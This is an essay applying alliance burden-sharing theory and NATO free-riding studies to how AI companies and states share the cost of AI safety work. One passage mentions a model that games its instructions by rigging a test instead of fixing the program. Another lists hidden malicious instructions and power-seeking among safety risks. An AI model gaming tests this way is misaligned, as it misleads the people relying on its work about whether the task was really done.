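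Large countries may spend more on defence because small allies free-ride, or because large countries have wider interests. Either cause would produce the same figures, so researchers cannot tell from the figures which one is at work. Plümper and Neumayer call this an identification problem. In principle a researcher could measure those interests and allow for them statistically, but they doubt that anyone can do this adequately. Conscription and national history also affect military budgets.

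Low spending is just as hard to interpret. Lanoszka's *Do Allies Really Free Ride* points out that an ally may spend little because it sees little threat or has struck a wider bargain with the superpower that protects it. Either way, it would look like a free rider in the spending figures.

### A test based on growth

Plümper and Neumayer tried to reduce the problem by studying changes in spending. A country with worldwide interests needs a much bigger military than Denmark does, but its military budget does not have to grow faster than Denmark's. They estimated how 12 US allies responded to growth in American and Soviet military spending between 1956 and 1988.

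They scored each ally by adding two numbers. The first is how much the ally's military spending grew for each 1% growth in American spending. The second is how much it grew for each 1% growth in Soviet spending, counting only years when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. An ally that fully matched either superpower's growth in this way would score 1, and they defined any ally that scored below 1 as a free rider.

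On this definition every ally except Portugal was a free rider, although the result for West Germany did not hold up in all their checks. Portugal scored about 1.1, West Germany 0.6, Norway 0.5 and Denmark 0.4. France and Britain scored below zero, at roughly −0.2 and −0.4. The correlation between the degree of free-riding and GDP was only 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Geography mattered more. Leaving out Portugal, which they treated as an outlier, allies free-rode less if they were closer to Moscow or to a member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. (Turkey is an exception, since it bordered the Soviet Union and scored about −0.2.)

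This supports half of the theory. Most allies did not fully match the superpowers, but the smaller allies fell no further short than the middle-sized ones. An earlier study by Glenn Palmer found that the larger non-American allies responded more strongly to American spending, but it used levels of spending and so has the identification problem.

The growth test ignores where each country started, a weakness Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge. In 1964 Britain spent 7.0% of its national product on defence and Norway spent 3.9%, yet Britain has the worst score of the 12. A country that was spending heavily and then gave up an empire would look like a free rider on this measure. In one check, they allowed each country its own long-run trend, which would account for a steady withdrawal from empire but not a sudden one.

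The score also sets a stricter standard than Olson and Zeckhauser's model, in which a free-riding ally cuts its spending when its partner spends more. Plümper and Neumayer count an ally as a free rider even if it raises its spending by half as much as the United States. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) found this kind of partial response in data from 1970 onwards. When American military spending rose by one percentage point of GDP, 13 NATO allies raised theirs by 0.1 to 0.2 points over the next four years.

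### Alliances other than NATO

NATO is a single alliance with one dominant member, so it may not be typical. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. He compared changes in military spending between members with large and small shares of their alliance's total GDP. If the theory applied generally, members with small shares should have held back on spending, but he found little evidence that they did.

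This is the broadest test of the hypothesis, and the result goes against it. The University of Virginia's Statecraft Lab (2021), where Alley was a research associate, offers two possible reasons. Security within an alliance may be less of a public good than the theory assumes, or members may bargain over contributions, whereas the theory assumes that each takes the others' spending as given. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* argues that an alliance can raise or lower its members' defence spending, depending on its terms and the bargaining around them.

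Alley's result makes it risky to assume that larger members will pay a disproportionate share wherever a group shares a public good. But it does not rule out exploitation in NATO. In the model, a dominant member makes the disproportion large, and many alliances have no member as dominant as the United States.

### Counting aid and peacekeeping

Military budgets leave out other ways a country may contribute to its allies' security. Foreign aid can stabilise a poor country, and peacekeepers can stop a war from spreading. Sandler and Shimizu therefore added foreign aid and UN peacekeeping payments to each member's military spending and divided the total by GDP.

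With this broader measure, the correlation with GDP in 2010 doubled from 0.27 to 0.54 and became significant at the 1% level. Part of the increase reflects wealth rather than size, because Canada, Germany, Denmark and Norway had modest military budgets but gave more in aid, while most of the newer and poorer members gave very little. With GDP per head held constant, the correlation was 0.40, still significant. Exploitation did not show up every year, even with the broader measure. In 2009 the correlation was only 0.24 and not significant.

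Kim and Sandler (2024), in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, used the same three kinds of spending to test how each ally responded to the combined spending of the others. They found that allies spent less when the others spent more, as the free-riding model predicts. *The Green Peace Dividend* found the opposite, but it covered a different period and looked only at how military spending responded to American military spending.

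What researchers count as security spending partly determines how much free-riding they find. *An expanded investigation of alliance security free riding* tried combinations that also included global health and environmental spending, and found that some components encouraged free-riding while others discouraged it. The choice is hard to avoid, because both including aid and leaving it out assume something about what allies owe one another.

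### Small members near Russia

In 1964 the ally with the biggest economy carried the biggest burden, but it no longer does. The change was already visible in 2019, when, according to SIPRI, Poland and the three Baltic states spent 2.0% to 2.1% of GDP on defence, more than France, Britain, Italy or Germany. Small members further from Russia spent much less, with Belgium at 0.9% and Luxembourg at 0.6%. By 2023 Poland had reached 3.83%, according to *Does Military Expenditure Impede Sustainable Development?* (2025).

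In The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members pledged to spend 5% of GDP a year by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related purposes such as infrastructure and civil preparedness. That August, NATO estimated that Poland would spend about 4.5% of GDP in 2025, Lithuania 4.0%, Latvia 3.7% and Estonia 3.4%. It estimated 3.2% for the United States, 2.4% for Germany and Britain, and just above 2% for France and Italy.

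The small NATO members near Russia now spend a larger share of GDP on defence than the large members do, though far less in dollars. In 2019 Estonia's military budget was $0.66 billion and that of the United States was $732 billion.

The prediction that economic size determines burden fails even if the Baltic states value defence more, as Greece and Turkey supposedly did. It also fails if the disproportion disappears in times of exceptional insecurity, as Olson and Zeckhauser expected. Pedersen and colleagues add another private motive: small allies fear that the United States may abandon them if they contribute too little. If so, the threat that Olson and Zeckhauser thought a large member could not credibly make may have become credible.

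Unlike the funding of the pipelines, the Hague pledge leaves each government paying the full cost of its own forces, and an extra billion from Lithuania does not oblige anyone else to pay. If every member met the target, burdens as a share of GDP would be roughly equal, but because of political pressure and fear of Russia, not because the marginal cost of defence had changed.

### What this means for a test on AI

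The NATO correlation was 0.490 in 1964 and 0.01 in 2019, so a single year of AI safety spending figures would be weak evidence. Ideally, a test would cover several years and include a change in the cost-sharing rules, because comparing NATO's pipelines with its armies is more informative than studying either alone.

Private interests are likely to complicate comparisons of AI safety spending at least as much as they did for defence. A large developer may spend heavily on safety because its customers demand it, just as the United States keeps aircraft carriers in the Pacific for reasons that have little to do with protecting small allies such as Luxembourg. The developer's spending would not show that smaller developers were contributing less than their share.

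The choice of measure can also reverse the answer. In 2019, comparing members' shares of the costs with their shares of the benefits made the United States look heavily exploited, while ranking members by the percentage of GDP they spent showed no exploitation. Anyone testing the hypothesis on AI companies or states should choose the measure before looking at the results.

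## How AI safety differs from alliance defence

Olson and Zeckhauser's basic model assumes that members' contributions add up, that the whole alliance benefits, that no ally can be excluded from the benefit, and that the danger comes from outside the alliance. AI safety departs from all four assumptions, and the departures differ in whether they make the largest companies and states more or less likely to pay more than their share.

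### When contributions do not add up

If one ally buys 4 units of defence and another buys 2, the alliance has 6. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out that contributions to many public goods do not add up this way. The largest single contribution sets the level of a best-shot good, as when several members pursue one overwhelmingly important prize that any of them might win for everyone. The smallest contribution sets the level of a weakest-link good, as when each member maintains one link of a chain.

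The rule changes who pays. In the earlier example, Big values the good at 6 and Small values it at 2, so Big receives 75% of the benefit.

| How contributions combine | Big buys | Small buys | Level of the good | Big's share of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added together | 6 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| Best-shot | 6 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| Weakest-link | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

Under the weakest-link rule, Small stops at 2 units, so a third unit from Big would achieve nothing. Big therefore pays half the cost but gets three quarters of the benefit, which is the reverse of exploitation.

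The best-shot result looks like the ordinary one, but Big is less certain to be the payer. If Big valued the good at 3 instead of 6, there would be two stable outcomes. Either Big buys 3 units and Small buys none, or Small buys 2 and Big buys none, because Big would rather have 2 free than pay for 3. A large member can therefore free-ride on a small one when they are fairly close in size.

Hirshleifer concluded that the shortage tends to be worse than usual for best-shot goods and much milder for weakest-link goods. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported the theory, which predicts the least free-riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods.

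However, the good news about weakest-link goods depends on the members being alike. Two allies who each value the good at 4 would both buy 4 units, which is efficient because each extra unit costs the pair 2. The efficient level for Big and Small is also 4, but they stop at 2. *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the United Nations (Sandler, 2023), concludes more generally that equal incomes help weakest-link goods and unequal incomes help best-shot goods. AI developers are very unequal, which is promising for research breakthroughs but much less so for anything that every developer has to do.

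### Which rule fits AI safety

A new alignment method (a way of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) is close to a best-shot good, because once one laboratory has found a method that works and shared it with the others, a second discovery adds little. Blomquist and colleagues put breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) in this category and suggest concentrating resources on them. It may be efficient for one provider to do such work, so uneven spending would not by itself show a problem.

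The fit is not exact, because nobody knows beforehand which laboratory will succeed, so several attempts improve the odds. A second-best method can also be worth having. *COVID-19 Activities* (2023), an economic analysis of the pandemic, makes this point about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which protected people less well than the mRNA vaccines but needed fewer doses and less cold storage. A crude alignment method that a small developer can afford might likewise be useful.

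A problem can also change type once a solution is found. Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot good, but vaccinating people is closer to a weakest-link good, because new strains emerge where few people are protected. Similarly, an alignment method protects people only if developers use it.

Preventing dangerous releases is closer to a weakest-link problem, in which safety depends mostly on the least careful developer whose models are good enough to be dangerous. If five developers hold back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and a sixth puts a similar one online, the caution of the five adds little safety. A careless company six months behind the frontier may be a threat, but one five years behind is not much of one.

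Some contributions to AI safety simply add up. For example, each incident report gives everyone a little more information. Blomquist and colleagues also include shared standards for assessing safety in this category, since these need broad participation to stop developers from moving to places with lighter rules. Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction should hold best for this kind of work.

In a weakest-link good, members tend to match one another's contributions, even when that means contributing less. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic allows for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This could be reasonable for Anthropic, because strict safeguards achieve less when a competitor has none. But it means one careless developer can lead careful ones to contribute less, which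 is a different problem from free-riding.

Matching upwards requires trust. In one of the games in *COVID-19 Activities*, two countries can each pay 5 for a quarantine. The quarantine brings each of them 7 if both pay and nothing if only one does, so neither gains from leaving the work to the other. But each should pay only if it thinks the other is more than 5/7, or 71%, likely to pay.

Mengesha's proposed remedy fits this problem well. Developers, cloud providers and governments would file plans for specified emergencies with a public registry, and some would post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Knowing one another's plans could give the parties the assurance they need, but it would not help much if they disagreed about where the danger begins. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed among players who wanted to cooperate but did not know how much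 they had to contribute to avert a catastrophe.

### Paying for somebody else's weak link

A large member can pay to raise the level that the weakest member sets. In the example above, Big could buy a third unit for itself and another for Small. That would cost 2 and be worth 2.4 to Big, so Big gains by helping. It would then pay for 4 of the 6 units, or 67% of the cost, which is still less than its 75% share of the benefit.

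But if Small expects help, it can stop paying. Big would still want 3 units on each side, so it would pay for all 6. Aid to the weakest link can therefore bring back the exploitation that the weakest-link rule had removed.

*COVID-19 Activities* works through a larger case with six countries, four of which cannot afford their part. Each part costs 5. Country A gains 28 if all six parts are in place, and every other country gains 7. A will pay 25 to cover itself and the four poor countries, because it still comes out 3 ahead. Country B pays only its own 5. A therefore pays 83% of the total cost and gets 44% of the total benefit. If no country had so much at stake, none would step in. Adding more countries able to help would not solve the problem, because each would prefer another to do it.

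The smallpox campaign shows that a large actor can gain enormously from strengthening weak links and still be slow to pay for it. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) found that money was hard to raise even though the world stood to gain more than 400 times the cost. According to the Center for Global Development, international donors provided $98 million, while the countries where the disease was endemic provided $200 million, about two thirds of the total. The United States now saves its entire contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against or treat the disease.

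The equivalent for a leading AI developer is to give weaker developers methods, tests or computing power. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that sharing methods would raise the minimum level of safety across the industry and that pooled computing would support smaller laboratories. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) gives this some theoretical support by showing that making it cheaper for even one member of a group to contribute can benefit every member. A free safety tool makes contributing cheaper, so releasing one can be in a large company's own interest.

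The comparison with smallpox fails when the weak link is weak by choice. A poor country without vaccines usually wants them, but a developer that skips safety tests to release a product sooner may already have access to good tests, and giving it another won't change much.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Safety spending is often a joint product, since it can benefit the company that pays as well as everyone else. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, listed the usual commercial reasons for making a product safe: customers may pay more for it, and the company protects its reputation and avoids lawsuits and burdensome regulation. They also stressed that people at technology companies care about the social effects of what they build.

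These reasons have become more concrete since 2019. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview for investors, the analyst Rolfes describes misbehaving AI agents as an operational risk that could lead to legal liability, slower deployments and a loss of trust among business customers. Rolfes also calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that safer models are often more useful. A model that games its instructions, for example by rigging a test instead of fixing the program, is both a safety concern and a worse product.

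Regulation can also reward safety work, because a company that already meets strict rules will gain customers when the rules take effect and its competitors are still catching up. Not every company that asks for regulation is trying to handicap its rivals, however. Askell and colleagues discuss Microsoft's request for rules on facial recognition, where safeguards might not be profitable unless the law required everyone to have them.

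The evidence on staff is mostly about people leaving. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken second place to products (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). When companies compete for a small number of researchers, a company may need a serious safety programme to keep them.

The clearest case of a joint product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. Researchers intended it as an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell and, according to the essay on closed-door research, helped make AI companies profitable. Counting the cost of that work purely as a contribution to the public would leave out the companies' very large return.

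Private benefits lead to different predictions from the exploitation hypothesis. The biggest spenders should be the companies with the most to lose from a failure, such as those that sell to banks and hospitals or have built a reputation for caution. These companies will often be large, though not necessarily. Free-riding should also be weaker, because a company can't win customers with a rival's reputation. If customers compare suppliers on safety, one company's spending may push its competitors to spend more.

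The type of work is also likely to differ, with companies funding safety work that customers notice and neglecting dangers that fall mainly on outsiders. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company had many people working on safety and focused more on practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and malicious instructions hidden in text, than on theoretical ones, such as models seeking power. This loosely fits the prediction, but the practical risks he listed also included biological weapons, whose victims would mostly not be customers.

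Askell and colleagues explain why private benefits are unlikely to be enough. Most customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as airline passengers can't inspect the software that flies the plane, so they can't pay more for the safer one. Unsafe products can also harm people who aren't customers. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers.

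Companies can recover some of their safety spending, which weakens the claim that they are making a sacrifice. Suppose a large company spends $100 million on safety and gets $80 million back through extra sales and avoided lawsuits, while a small company spends $10 million and gets $2 million back. The large company accounts for 91% of the spending but only 71% of the net cost. If the large company got the whole $100 million back, it would have sacrificed nothing, although others might still benefit greatly from its work.

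Safety budgets can also understate what companies sacrifice. They omit the advantage a company may lose by delaying a release and the revenue it gives up by refusing to build a lucrative product. Askell and colleagues count both as costs of responsible development, but note that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research without paying for it.

### What companies keep to themselves

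The United States could not easily have defended West Germany while leaving Belgium exposed, but an AI company can withhold a safety finding from other developers. If it does, they cannot free-ride on the finding, and the money spent on it does not contribute to shared knowledge.

Companies certainly withhold some safety research, but the evidence about how much is anecdotal. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects most of it and is, by its own account, speculative in places. French-Owen wrote that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished and that the company should publish more of it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risks, though he acknowledged that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said that he met resistance when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks.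 These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because research on existential risk is only a small part of the safety work at a company like OpenAI.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers faced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former employees said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The embargo applied to strategic papers in general, so it is weak evidence of how the company treats safety research. Two Anthropic researchers described a more open policy, under which staff weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort and risks of publishing it. One of them said in late 2023 that Anthropic published safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, but did not publish everything.

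According to the essay, most of the unpublished work probably goes unpublished for dull reasons. Writing a good paper takes time, and many improvements seem too small or too close to earlier work to be worth writing up. Commercial motives may explain some of the rest. A company might want to be the only one with a safer product. It might also withhold a technique that is too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

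Some safety findings are dual-use, meaning they could also help people do harm or build more powerful models. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards is an obvious example. Research on the inner workings of models is a harder case, since it can make oversight easier but also show how to make a model more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They suggest sharing such work through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the principles but not the sensitive details. A company that withholds a dual-use finding may be serving the public, but measuring contributions by published papers would count this as a failure to contribute.

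Competition law gives companies another reason to be cautious about sharing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have done so because they feared regulators. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies less sure about what they could share. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because companies that don't want to share can use competition law as an excuse.

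The self-driving car industry suggests that AI companies could share less of what they know about safety as it becomes more commercially valuable. In an April 2025 study described in the closed-door essay, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry and found that they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive asset. One called data "the new gold". Companies were therefore reluctant to share what they had learned from crashes.

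If a leading company withholds its safety work, smaller companies have to hire safety researchers of their own, so their spending rises. For a best-shot good, that extra spending is mostly duplication. A more equal division of costs could then be a sign of waste, for example if five companies each pay to discover the same thing.

A middle course is to share within a club. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members, as of late 2025, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 four of them signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, though public descriptions do not make clear whether they also agreed to exchange solutions. Such arrangements are attractive because, according to *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), private and common interests are easier to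 align for a club good, which its providers can limit to those who have paid. The drawback is that the weakest developers, whose failures could hurt everyone, are the most likely to be outside the club.

A company's safety work can still benefit outsiders when it is kept secret. If an unpublished technique stops a model from helping a terrorist, the people who would have been attacked benefit. Secrecy only prevents others from using the technique themselves.

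### When the contributors create the danger

NATO's members paid for protection against the Soviet Union, whereas the largest AI developers are paying largely to reduce dangers from systems they are building themselves. The same goes for states. Chatham House, a London research institute, reports that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Investment is a poor measure of danger, since much of it pays for harmless products, but it roughly indicates where the most capable systems will come from.

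The polluter-pays principle holds that whoever causes pollution should pay to prevent it or clean it up. Few people would call a factory generous for installing a filter on its own chimney, even if it spent more on filters than the rest of the town combined. By the same reasoning, a developer that tests its own dangerous model is covering a cost it created. Blomquist and colleagues come close to this argument when they compare AI with climate change, where rich countries have used far more than their share of the atmosphere.

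Whether a large actor pays more than its share depends on the standard used. Suppose a group spends $100 million on AI safety, and one large actor has 25% of the group's income, does 80% of the risky development and pays 70% of the bill. That actor pays more than its share if shares are based on income, but less if they are based on risky development.

| | Large actor | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
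| Actual spending | $70 million | $30 million |
| Due in proportion to income | $25 million | $75 million |
| Due in proportion to risky development | $80 million | $20 million |

If costs are shared according to income, the large actor pays nearly three times what it should. If they are shared according to risk, it pays $10 million too little and the others pay 50% more than they should. Olson instead compares an actor's share of the cost with its share of the benefit. If the large actor received 40% of the benefit, it would count as exploited in his sense while still paying too little for the risk it creates.

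Shares also don't show whether total spending is large enough. If making the group safe would take $200 million, the large actor would owe $160 million under the polluter-pays principle and the others $40 million. Everyone would be underpaying, and the large actor would be short by $90 million instead of $10 million.

The polluter-pays argument undermines the idea that others owe a large AI company anything in return for paying more. It does not refute the prediction that large actors will pay more, because a company that causes a danger still doesn't bear the harm that falls on others, so its incentives are much as the model describes. The argument also points to another way to contribute. A developer can reduce the risk by building more slowly, whereas most NATO allies believed that buying fewer tanks would not make the Soviet Union less dangerous. Building more slowly might reduce the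 risk more than everything the developer spends on safety.

One reply is that small developers can also cause great harm. Risk isn't strictly proportional to the amount of development, and a company with few safeguards may create more risk per dollar spent on development than a company with many. Suppose that in the example the other developers' work is twice as dangerous per unit. The large actor's share of the risk then falls from 80% to 67%, so its 70% of the spending is slightly more than its share. Nobody can measure relative danger that precisely, so the polluter-pays standard can't settle close cases. It is more useful when the gap is wide, as it would be if the large actor paid only 30%.

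The other reply is that everyone benefits from AI. People in countries that train no advanced models still use them, so it seems fair that they should help pay to make them safe. This has some force, but Blomquist and colleagues caution that developing countries can't be expected to ignore how costs and benefits are distributed today because they are promised abundance later. Many users are also paying already. If a developer covers its safety costs by charging more for subscriptions, its customers pay part of what the accounts list as the company's cost.

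## Measuring who pays more than their share

A contributor's burden is its contribution divided by a measure of its size. Studies of NATO nearly always divide military spending by national income. AI safety has no such convention, so two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same safety budgets by choosing different measures of size.

### What each denominator measures

GDP, revenue and profit measure ability to pay. Dividing safety spending by one of them estimates who gives up the most relative to what they have. GDP is a crude guide, because a populous country can have a large economy and still be poor. India's economy is several times the size of Norway's, but Norwegians can afford far more per person. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that the outcome of their model would be very regressive if the larger ally had the lower income per head.

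Training compute (the computing power used to train models), AI investment and research spending roughly measure how much a company or state contributes to AI risk. They are rough because a careful developer and a reckless one can use the same number of chips. Anyone who accepts the polluter-pays principle can judge whether a company or state pays more than its share by dividing its safety spending by one of these measures and comparing the result with that of others.

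Population, AI use and exposure to harm measure benefit. Only these measures test the exploitation hypothesis directly, because it is about how shares of cost compare with shares of benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser used national income as a stand-in for benefit. This works well when countries have the same tastes and income per head, because a country with twice as many people then has twice the income and gets twice the benefit. It is less convincing for AI because countries differ so much in how they use the technology.

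The right measure of benefit depends on the danger. Safety work that stops chatbots from giving bad medical advice mostly benefits their users. But in an engineered pandemic, a country with hardly any AI users has as much to lose per person as any other, so population is a better measure than the number of users.

### An example with five members

Suppose a group has five members, A to E, with these amounts in billions of dollars.

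| Member | GDP | AI spending | Safety budget | Safety as % of GDP | Safety as % of AI spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| B | 400 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| C | 200 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 25 |
| D | 100 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 |
| E | 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 |

As a share of GDP, A has the heaviest burden, and the burden gets lighter with each smaller member. The rank correlation between size and burden is +1, as Olson and Zeckhauser would have predicted. If the same safety budgets are measured as a share of AI spending, the order reverses and the correlation is −1.

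The reversal happens because safety spending grows faster than GDP from the smallest member to the largest, but more slowly than AI spending. A's GDP is 20 times E's, its safety budget is 60 times E's, and its AI spending is 500 times E's.

Real AI spending is at least as lopsided. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics. American GDP is less than twice China's. So a state's safety budget could easily seem generous relative to its GDP but tiny relative to its AI industry.

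Comparing shares of the total leads to the same two answers. A accounts for 65% of the group's safety spending, 57% of its GDP and 87% of its AI spending. So it pays more than its share if shares are based on ability to pay, measured by GDP, and less if they are based on contribution to risk, measured by AI spending. Both comparisons are accurate, and in negotiations A's diplomats would presumably cite the GDP figure while everyone else's would cite the AI spending figure.

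The others exploit A in Olson's sense if A gets less than 65% of the benefit, and neither figure shows whether it does. If benefit is proportional to population and all five members have equal populations, A gets 20% of the benefit and pays more than three times its share. If A instead has 70% of the group's population, it pays slightly less than its share.

### What to count as a contribution

The numerator is harder to measure than the denominator, partly because it is unclear what counts as safety. The narrowest definition would include only research on catastrophic risks, while the broadest might include everything a company does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", which could cover almost anything Anthropic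 does.

Existing datasets don't help much. Stanford HAI groups governance with AI infrastructure, models and research in a single investment category, which totaled $143.2 billion in 2025. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes the fields in the research group Epoch AI's database of leading AI companies. They cover revenue, funding, staff, usage and compute spending, but not safety spending.

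A lot of safety work happens inside product teams. Suppose ten engineers build a customer-service agent and spend a fifth of their time making sure it doesn't leak private data. Their company could report ten safety staff, two or none. One rule would be to count only the work that the company would drop if it cared only about sales. This is right in principle, because it separates the public contribution from the private benefit, but outsiders can't check which work the company would drop.

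Government pledges often cover several years, and treating a five-year total as an annual budget overstates yearly spending fivefold. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) compares funding for AI safety institutes. The European Union had not specified a period for its initial budget, so the Center assumed five years. If the money was meant to last three years, the annual figure is two thirds higher, and if it was meant to last ten, the figure is half as large. The American figure was the maximum authorised, not the amount spent.

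Some contributions are not made in money. A cloud company might give a university computing credits with a list price of $1 million. The gift costs the company the rent it could have charged someone else for the chips, or little more than the electricity if they would otherwise have been idle. A researcher could count credits at less than their list price, much as one of the 1960s foreign-aid datasets discounted loans, and should leave out any credits the university never used.

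Seconded staff can be counted twice or not at all. If a company lends researchers to a state institute and keeps paying them, the institute's budget will not include their salaries, and the company might not count them as safety staff. The simplest rule is to assign each salary to whoever pays it.

Classified work is the hardest to measure because nobody outside government can count it. Large states have larger intelligence agencies and probably do more secret testing of AI models, so leaving this work out will tend to understate their burdens.

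An error of this kind, which varies with size, is more serious than a uniform one. If all five members in the example reported only half their safety spending, every burden would be wrong but the ranking would stay the same. A small uneven error could change the GDP result, since A would tie with B at 0.5% of GDP if 1 of its 6 billion turned out not to be safety work. Changing the AI-spending result would take a much larger error, since A would need more than 14 billion in unrecorded safety spending, over twice its recorded budget, to overtake B.

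Budget figures, however accurate, don't show what the money buys. Mallory, Germanovich and colleagues (2024) tried to address this for defence in *Burdensharing and Its Discontents*, using an index that combines inputs, such as spending on equipment, with outputs, such as the ability to move troops by air. They put the American share of collective defence in Europe and Asia at about 47%, which they considered disproportionate but less lopsided than some people claim. The allies supplied more of the personnel and ground forces, while the United States supplied more of the air forces, naval forces and intelligence.

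An index for AI safety could similarly combine budgets with published tests and free tools. But someone would have to choose the weights, such as how many research papers equal one good test suite, and a different choice could change who ranks first.

### What a small group can show

A strong correlation arises by chance more easily in a small group than in a large one. To reach significance at the 5% level, Olson and Zeckhauser needed a correlation of 0.506 with 12 aid donors and about 0.46 with 14 NATO members. With 97 members of the United Nations, about 0.17 would have been enough.

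The claim about companies is very hard to test with a rank correlation because there are so few frontier developers. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and the correlation must be at least 0.9 to be significant on a one-tailed test, which allows only one pair of neighbours to be out of order. With four companies, only a perfect match is significant. With three, no result can be significant, because even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

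An insignificant result also doesn't show that size has no effect. If the true correlation were 0.4, a sample of 12 would reach the 0.506 needed for significance only about one time in three. Companies also don't make their decisions independently. A new law or a public scandal can push all of them to spend more at once, and five companies then provide less evidence than five independent cases would.

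One extreme member can also determine the result. Without the United States, the 1964 NATO correlation falls from 0.490 to 0.36, which is not significant with 13 members. Rank correlation limits this problem because it ranks the United States only one place above West Germany, even though the US economy was more than six times as large. Methods that use the actual amounts give an outlier far more weight.

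The same thing happens with group averages. The five members in the example together spend 8% as much on safety as on AI, but without A the figure is 22%, so the average mostly reflects A's spending. The United States accounted for 83% of the world's private AI investment in 2025, so a worldwide average would mostly reflect US spending.

A single decision by the largest member can also change the correlation sharply. If A cut its safety budget from 6 to 1.5, its burden as a share of GDP would fall from the highest of the five to the lowest, and the correlation would fall from +1 to 0, although the other four had changed nothing. It is better to report the result with and without the largest member than to leave that member out, because the theory predicts the largest disproportion when one member is dominant.

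### Data on companies

The best current figures on compute come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five developers in December 2025. It measures compute in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, or the equivalent in other chips.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
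| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Most of the ranges overlap, so even the ranking by size is uncertain. Google DeepMind might be first or third. The figures also include the compute that runs finished models for customers, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025. Someone who cares mainly about the risk from new and more capable models would want to leave that compute out.

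These are estimates of use, and ownership is distributed very differently. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Google owned around a quarter of the total, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind used less than half of Google's share. The rest went to cloud customers and to products such as recommendation systems. Dividing Google DeepMind's safety spending by all of Google's compute would therefore understate its burden by more than half.

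There can be several revenue figures for the same company. Anthropic's actual revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Its annualised revenue at the end of the year, which projects the latest sales over a full twelve months, was $9 billion. A safety budget of $100 million would be 2.2% of actual revenue and 1.1% of annualised revenue. Actual revenue is the right figure to compare with a year's spending.

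Anthropic's filing is valuable because companies that sell shares to the public have to publish audited accounts. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only through press reports. The accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to capefearadvisors' investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

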